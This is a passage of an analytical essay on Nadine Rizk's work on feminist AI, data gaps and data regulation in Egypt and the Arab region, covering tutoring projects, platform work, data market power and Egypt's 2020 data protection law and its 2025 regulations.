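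Two other projects come from the Feminist AI Research Network's Middle East and North Africa hub, which Rizk leads. She defines feminist AI as taking apart historic biases and building systems on principles such as justice, transparency and pluralism. The hub supports researchers who do this, so the projects are mostly other people's work.

A+ Alliance's *The Network of Arab Women in AI (NAWAI) is pioneering feminist data* describes a project by five researchers and activists led by Laila Shereen Sakr and her colleagues. They set out to define a feminist language dataset and to examine how far large language models follow the principles of data feminism, which include challenging power and taking account of context. For the resulting paper, *Applying Data Feminism Principles to Assess Bias in English and Arabic NLP* (2025), the team wrote a scoring scheme and used it to assess how a random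 sample of research papers on language technology in the two languages presented their datasets. The results were mostly unfavourable. They are useful evidence about researchers' habits, but they do not measure how biased any Arabic model is, and a scoring scheme for papers is still some way from a training dataset.

*UNDP AI trust talk*, a 2025 presentation on Arabic language technology, mainly recommends building AI tools with authentic Arabic text. Developers often translate English material because it is plentiful, but the translations can carry over negative stereotypes about Arabs. Even a very large Arabic dataset can therefore be unsuitable if it relies on translated text.

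The hub's other project is a tutoring system for girls' community schools in Upper Egypt, the poorer south of the country. These schools have one classroom for girls of different ages, so one teacher teaches several levels of maths at once. The system uses generative AI to help her give each girl suitable work in Arabic. Soudi, Ali and colleagues presented it in *Generative AI-Based Tutoring System for Upper Egypt Community Schools* (2023), a paper for a conference in Dublin. Rizk and Schonwetter call the system a prototype and report no test of whether girls learn more with it.

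Results from Nigeria give some reason for hope. According to the World Bank's *The future is Africa*, pupils in an after-school programme in Edo state made significant gains after six weeks of AI tutoring with guidance from teachers. But they also got extra lessons and adult attention, which community schools in Upper Egypt may be less able to offer. EnterpriseAM's *Egypt debuts sovereign AI, but educators are split* reports that Egypt's communications ministry went ahead on a larger scale in early 2026, launching Karnak, a national language model, and Sia, an AI tutor for high school students. Some educators fear that pupils will stop thinking for themselves.

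The tutoring system may well be worthwhile, but it is a different kind of remedy from the survey or the datasets. It uses AI to help girls whom the school system has neglected, but does not fill the gaps in official data.

### The risks of being counted

Some people have good reasons to prefer being invisible in data, though Rizk tends to treat invisibility as a harm. Her centre works with women who sell goods informally through Facebook and WhatsApp. As she acknowledged on the podcast, they fear that the government will tax them if it includes them. The centre helps them get tax breaks so that registering does not immediately cost them money. This is sensible, but Rizk did not say how many women had received a tax break, and a government short of money can withdraw one later.

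For *What's Cooking?*, Mourad (2026) spent six months with 25 women in Greater Cairo who cook at home and sell the food informally, studying the relationships and household knowledge that keep their businesses going. An official register might describe this way of working badly. Recording each woman as a small catering firm would make her visible in the data, but officials might then expect her to meet rules written for restaurants.

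Fear of surveillance is harder to address than fear of tax, because a tax break does nothing for a migrant or an activist who fears the police. Rizk and Schonwetter note that governments in the region are introducing digital identity schemes and biometric passports while fewer than half of Arab countries have a data protection law, and that national security agencies hold personal data. Oxfam's *Artificial Intelligence and Social and Gender Justice Activism in MENA* warns that facial recognition and predictive policing are already threatening rights in the region.

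Counting people does not always require identifying them. A labour force survey needs a sample of households, and the statistics agency can remove the names before anyone else sees the answers. Policymakers would then know that many women work as cleaners without having a list of the cleaners. Rizk's proposals for surveys and disaggregated figures mostly need only this kind of anonymous data. The pandemic payment was different, because the ministry had to know whom to pay. Targeted aid therefore still carries a risk, and whether it is worth taking depends on the value of the benefit and on what other officials may do with the list. According to PBS SoCal, some day labourers welcomed the 2021 registration drive, which came with free insurance.

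### Inclusion without power

A more radical criticism is that bringing people into data and AI may change very little for them. An organisation can include people in the right proportions while others still control the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, calls this the "paradox of participation". *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* gives the example of data labelling, in which people mark up images and text so that software can learn from them. Workers at one labelling company, Samasource, took part in AI development but earned about 8 dollars a day, while the company made 19 million dollars in 2019. *Data Work in Egypt*, by Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2026), studies Egyptians who do this kind of work.

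Png discusses the Global Partnership on AI, in partnership with IDRC, as one of the "inclusive" initiatives, and says that such initiatives have not found adequate ways to correct imbalances of power. Rizk sat on one of the Partnership's working groups, and IDRC funds her hub. But Png also admires a 2017 conference on AI and inclusion as an effort at solidarity, and this was apparently the Rio de Janeiro symposium in which Rizk took part.

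Rizk can reply that she wants women to design algorithms and make policy as well as appear in datasets. She and Schonwetter also argue that regulation should require developers to involve representatives of the people a system affects. Women drivers would gain some of the power that Png has in mind if they could help set the bonus rule, but not if a company merely asked for their views and kept the rule.

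The projects have not yet gone that far. Adding gig workers to a survey would give them no say over their pay, and the tutoring system does not give the girls' schools more teachers. In his conversation with Rizk, Omer Shah worried that AI encourages governments to make technical adjustments instead of lasting political and social changes. Rizk was more optimistic and expected local entrepreneurs, researchers and officials to achieve "small wins" over time. Her optimism is reasonable for problems caused by missing data, because a statistics agency can often fix them without anyone having to give something up. It is less convincing for the ride-hailing bonus, because the company would have to give up a rule that benefits it.

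## Who should control data, and what rules does Rizk propose?

Ride-hailing companies will rarely give up a profitable pay rule unless forced to, so Rizk also looks to regulators. She discusses regulation most fully in her 2024 working paper with Tobias Schonwetter, which covers low- and middle-income countries in general and looks most closely at Egypt and South Africa. From a review of literature and existing rules, they selected six problems for regulators: digital divides, the concentration of data in large firms, biased data and algorithms, data that crosses borders, work on digital platforms, and intellectual property, including who owns data.

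They call three of these urgent: concentration, platform work and intellectual property. They argue that in all three, imbalances between the parties help large firms grow larger. The list reflects an economist's priorities and omits biased algorithms, which the paper discusses at greatest length. They also mostly mean that these issues are urgent to study, and the paper contains few rules that a parliament could adopt.

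Rizk and Schonwetter close with five principles. Regulators should draw on several disciplines. Different countries' rules should work together. Governments should write rules with the help of citizens and small firms, and bring them into line with their neighbours' rules. They should consider carefully whether an old law can cover a new technology or they need a new kind of rule. Finally, states, companies and civil society should cooperate, and each country needs capable regulators of its own. Few people would object to any of this, which limits its usefulness. For example, the third principle gives no guidance to a government whose citizens want a different rule from the one its neighbours have adopted.

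### How data becomes market power

Data asymmetry is unequal ownership of and access to data, chiefly between large firms and small ones. For example, a ride-hailing app in Cairo with several years of trip records can predict where passengers will want cars on a Thursday evening and send drivers there in advance. Its passengers wait less, so more people use it, which attracts more drivers and produces more records. The company can also reuse those records for another business, such as food delivery, at almost no extra cost. An app that opened last month has to guess where to send drivers, so its customers wait longer and it may lose them before it has enough data to improve, in which case the lack of data has become a barrier to entering the market.

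Rizk and Schonwetter add that the barrier is higher when a domestic newcomer competes with an international platform that pays little local tax. They say it is also higher when the state keeps its own data closed, because the newcomer can't use public traffic or population figures as a substitute.

They offer no measurements of the effect in Egypt, and it is unlikely to be equally strong in every market. Once a company has data from enough Thursdays, more data does little to improve its forecasts of Thursday demand, and a rival with enough money can enter the market by subsidising fares.

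Most of the proposed remedies come from other people's reports. The World Bank wants regulators to enforce ordinary competition law and give potential rivals access to essential market data. Reviews of South African policy recommended checking mergers for harm to competition, placing duties on dominant firms, and setting up "data units" with the power to demand information. Rizk and Schonwetter also support tax breaks for small firms that build on data. Sharing data between competitors threatens the privacy of the people it describes, since a record of a woman's daily trips shows where she lives and works even without her name. The South African proposals therefore include rules on anonymising data and on who may access it.

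Something similar happens between countries. Passengers in Cairo generate trip records, a foreign platform combines them with records from other cities, and its engineers use them to build forecasting software. An Egyptian delivery firm then pays to use software that Egyptian data helped improve. Rizk and Schonwetter take this account from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, and say the pattern resembles colonial-era inequities. Most of the value arises where the engineers and computers are, so keeping the raw records in Egypt would not be enough to create an Egyptian software industry.

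Egypt's plans fit this description for now. AFTE expects the government to rely on private companies' cross-border AI services until it has its own infrastructure. Karnak, the national language model launched in 2026, is an early attempt to do more of the work in Egypt.

### Ride-hailing rules and a home-services app

Rizk and Schonwetter use Egypt's ride-hailing rules, Resolution No. 2180 of 2019, as an example of how regulation can make concentration worse. Small firms and their drivers could not afford the payments the rules required, and local businesses thought the government had tailored the rules to large companies such as Uber.

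The two authors do not give the sums, but suppose a licence costs a million pounds a year. A company that sells ten million rides can recover the money by adding 10 piastres to each fare, but one that sells 100,000 rides would have to add 10 pounds and would lose many of its passengers. A fee that rises with the number of rides would avoid putting small companies at this disadvantage. The account comes from Rizk's earlier work and reflects how small firms saw the rules. It includes no count of the firms that closed or stayed out of the market because of them.

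They present FilKhedma, an Egyptian platform for home services, as a success story. Rizk's centre assessed it for Fairwork, which scores platforms out of ten. One requirement for earning a point for fair conditions is a written policy on how the company manages and protects data. After talks with Rizk's team, FilKhedma agreed to adopt a policy that met Fairwork's requirement and complied with the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

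The case suggests that a small company may change its written policy when researchers explain what is missing and offer a better score. It provides much less evidence about what happened to the workers, since a company can promise a cleaner access to her records while its staff ignore her emails. The only account comes from the team that both advised and scored the company. FilKhedma was also willing to talk, and a multinational might not be. To learn more, researchers would have to interview workers on several platforms before and after such talks.

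Fairwork's studies in Egypt and South Africa also found that local start-ups treated workers better than large multinationals did. Rizk and her colleagues conclude that governments should offer start-ups incentives and work with them on fair conditions. Tying any incentive to a firm's conduct rather than its nationality would be safer, because a start-up that treats 200 workers well may behave differently once it has 20,000.

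Platforms also have power over workers because they control the workers' data. A cleaner with 300 good reviews on one app starts from nothing on another if she cannot take the reviews with her. Whether she has any right to them is partly a question of intellectual property. Rizk and Schonwetter quote Francis Gurry, then head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, who asked whether the incentives should lie with the person the data describes or with whoever collected it. Gurry left the question open, and so do they. They want to protect people who collect and create data and also to make data easier to share and reuse, but these aims often conflict.

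Text and data mining, in which software analyses large collections of documents, raises the same difficulty. A Cairo start-up that trains an Arabic chatbot on newspaper articles has to copy them, which may infringe copyright unless the law makes an exception. A broad exception would help the start-up, but it would help Google just as much, and the newspapers would get nothing. Rizk and Schonwetter complain that some governments are already settling such questions haphazardly because there is too little research. South Africa, for instance, has granted a patent for an invention created by an AI system called DABUS.

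### Localisation, sovereignty and protectionism

Governments that want more benefit from their countries' data often begin by restricting where it can go. Rizk and Schonwetter use UNCTAD's definitions to distinguish several related policies. Data localisation requires a company to store or process data on servers inside the country. Data sovereignty is the state's claim to control its territory's data, which UNCTAD's definition allows it to appropriate as it sees fit. Data protectionism means regulating data flows to give domestic firms a competitive advantage.

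If Egypt requires an app for booking doctors' appointments to keep patients' records on a server in Cairo, that is localisation, even if an American company owns the server. If Egypt insists on controlling the records because the app collected them in Egypt, it is claiming sovereignty. If it bans only foreign apps from sending records abroad, so that a local rival can catch up, that is protectionism. A single rule can do all three, and a government that wants to shelter its own firms may well justify the rule on privacy grounds.

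Rizk and Schonwetter want poorer countries to gain more from their data, but they advise governments against restricting its movement across borders. Small firms sell through global platforms and depend on foreign digital services, and a translator in Cairo cannot work for a client in Berlin without sending files abroad. Restrictions may also put off foreign investors.

Rizk and Schonwetter's case for open data flows is a little awkward, because they also warn that cross-border flows can help dominant firms become more dominant. They would let data cross borders and address that dominance through competition law, taxation and privacy rules. This works if a regulator in Cairo or Nairobi can enforce its decisions against a company whose managers and servers are on another continent. But they doubt that a single country can regulate the digital sector effectively, so their case depends on cooperation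 between countries, most of which does not exist yet.

### Egypt's data protection law

Egypt has meanwhile tightened its own control over data. In a March 2024 conversation with Shah, Rizk complained that the 2020 data protection law still lacked the detailed rules needed to apply it. The law had given the communications minister six months to issue these executive regulations. According to Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), the minister's decree appeared on 1 November 2025, more than five years after the law, and took effect the next day. Companies had until 1 November 2026 to comply.

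The regulations are therefore in force and the grace period is over. Other regulators also seem to be starting to apply the law. On 29 November, Shorouk News' *اشتراط الموافقة المسبقة من العميل* (2026) reported that Egypt's financial regulator was making companies amend their insurance policies to comply, including by requiring the customer's prior consent.

The law gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to be told of any breach. But they must pay to use most of these rights, and the regulator may set fees of up to 20,000 pounds, according to the translation in Andersen's *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026). That ceiling is 40 times the monthly payment that informal workers received during the pandemic. A high fee would prevent the people Rizk worries about most from using these rights.

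Companies need permission from the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Centre, to send personal data abroad. According to Legal 500's *Strategic Challenges and Opportunities in Cross-Border Data Transfers*, they must get approval for each destination country and describe who will receive the data, how they will protect it and how long they will keep it. Fees depend on the number of records. According to Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Egypt's Executive Regulation for the Personal Data Protection Law*, a transfer licence costs half as much as a standard one.

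An application counts as rejected if the regulator does not answer it in time. Masaar points out that the law gives the regulator 90 days but the regulations give it 90 working days, which is more than four months. A company that completed its application in July 2026 could still have been waiting for an answer when the deadline passed.

A fee based on the number of records is easier on small firms than a flat one, but even a ten-person start-up must also appoint a data protection officer and document its security. FilKhedma's European-style policy would no longer be enough, because a firm that complies with the GDPR still needs an Egyptian licence.

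These rules allow data to leave the country with permission, so they are not localisation in the strict sense. Egypt's 2025 AI strategy goes further. AFTE describes its long-term plan as building databases and cloud systems inside Egypt, minimising transfers abroad, and eventually earning the government money from the data. Rizk contributed to the previous strategy, but the new one does not name its experts. When she talks about local benefit, she mostly means opportunities for small firms and better policies for people who are missing from the data, and government revenue does not guarantee either.

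The law also shows how a state that controls data can lock it. The law does not cover data held by the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service or the Administrative Control Authority. If one of these bodies asks on grounds of national security, the regulator must tell a company or organisation to erase, withhold or stop circulating personal data. On the face of it, officials could use this power to suppress a labour group's list of workers injured on a large state building site, even if every worker listed wanted it published.

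Rizk and Schonwetter anticipate some of this danger. They describe a data protection law as a minimum, give priority to open data and freedom of information laws, and endorse a call for autonomous regulators. These are sensible safeguards, but Egypt has introduced the controls first. It still has no freedom of information law, and AFTE says the data protection law is vague and gives the communications ministry broad powers.

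### Common rules for Africa

Much of the cooperation that Rizk and Schonwetter's proposals need would have to come from regional bodies such as the African Union. The Union adopted a Data Policy Framework in 2022 and announced its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, a month before their paper appeared. The strategy calls for "unified national approaches" and for governments to involve many different groups. Both documents are guidance, which member states can ignore. The Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection has more force because it is a treaty, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. It took from 2014 to 2023 to come into effect.

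National competition law has moved faster. Rizk and Schonwetter cite a report by the law firm Baker McKenzie that identified significant developments in 19 African countries in about a year, including Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. However, a stronger competition law does not necessarily cover data. The South African proposals for data units are the most specific in the paper, but they are only recommendations.

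Egypt's 2025 regulations show how far Africa is from common rules. An Egyptian company that wants to send customer records to Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco needs approval for all three. The regulator could make this easier by publishing a list of countries whose data protection it accepts. According to Legal 500, Egypt's system could become a reference point for the Middle East and Africa. But if other countries copied the licences without recognising one another's approvals, the same company could face similar paperwork in all four countries.

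### Rizk's three tensions and Omer Shah's doubts

Rizk hopes for similar cooperation in the Arab region. In her conversation with Shah, she named three tensions that shape the future of AI there. Technology can either widen or narrow inequality. Arab governments have historically promoted economic freedoms more than civil liberties, and big technology companies more than small businesses. Investment tends to go into technology, with less attention to laws, the business environment and people's skills.

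Egypt's recent record supports her complaint about civil liberties. The Open Data Policy gives start-ups data to work with, but citizens have no independent appeal if an agency refuses their request. The data protection law restricts companies but exempts the security agencies.

Rizk still thinks the region can use AI to create work and include more people. She points to its many young graduates and the growth of entrepreneurship since the Arab Spring. She thinks this depends on rich countries leading a regional surge in investment and on governments harmonising their laws, especially on data, as Europe has done. She calls the will to collaborate the region's biggest challenge and does not claim to know how realistic it is.

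There is little sign of it so far. The July 2026 Economic Research Forum column *The political economy of algorithms in the Middle East* says many governments in the region still approach AI mainly in terms of national competitiveness, and warns that the Gulf's spending could widen the gap with poorer and conflict-affected states. Europe's example is also hard to follow, because the European Union can pass data laws that bind its members, and the Arab states have no comparable institution.

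Shah's pessimism is more about his fear that technical adjustments will replace political solutions than about whether governments will cooperate. He sees Mecca as an example. He lived between Jeddah and Mecca from 2017 to 2019 and studied how the Saudi authorities use technology to manage the pilgrimage. Start-ups there use computer vision to detect overcrowding, and robots hand out holy water and answer simple questions about ritual. These projects rely heavily on the knowledge of Mecca's pilgrim guides, but Shah says navigation and crowd-management technology diminishes and disrupts the guides' work.

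Rizk and Shah agree on a good deal, and both warn that technology won't solve social problems by itself. They differ mainly over what political will can achieve. Rizk, who works in a country with heavy debts and high youth unemployment, thinks political will is what is most often missing. Shah studied a government that had plenty of money and determination and encouraged young Saudis to start technology companies, but he still saw experienced workers lose out. His example raises a difficulty for Rizk, who wants the rich countries to lead.

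Rizk asks for political will directed at inclusion, and the Saudi projects had other aims, so they do not refute her. But she does not explain why a government that benefits from controlling data would decide to share it. Shah offers no help to an official who has to draft a rule on data transfers, whereas Rizk and Schonwetter at least set out the trade-offs. On who controls data, events in Egypt have so far supported Shah's pessimism more than Rizk's hope. The 2025 regulations mainly gave the state more say over what companies do with data, and the public still has no legal right to see the data the state holds.
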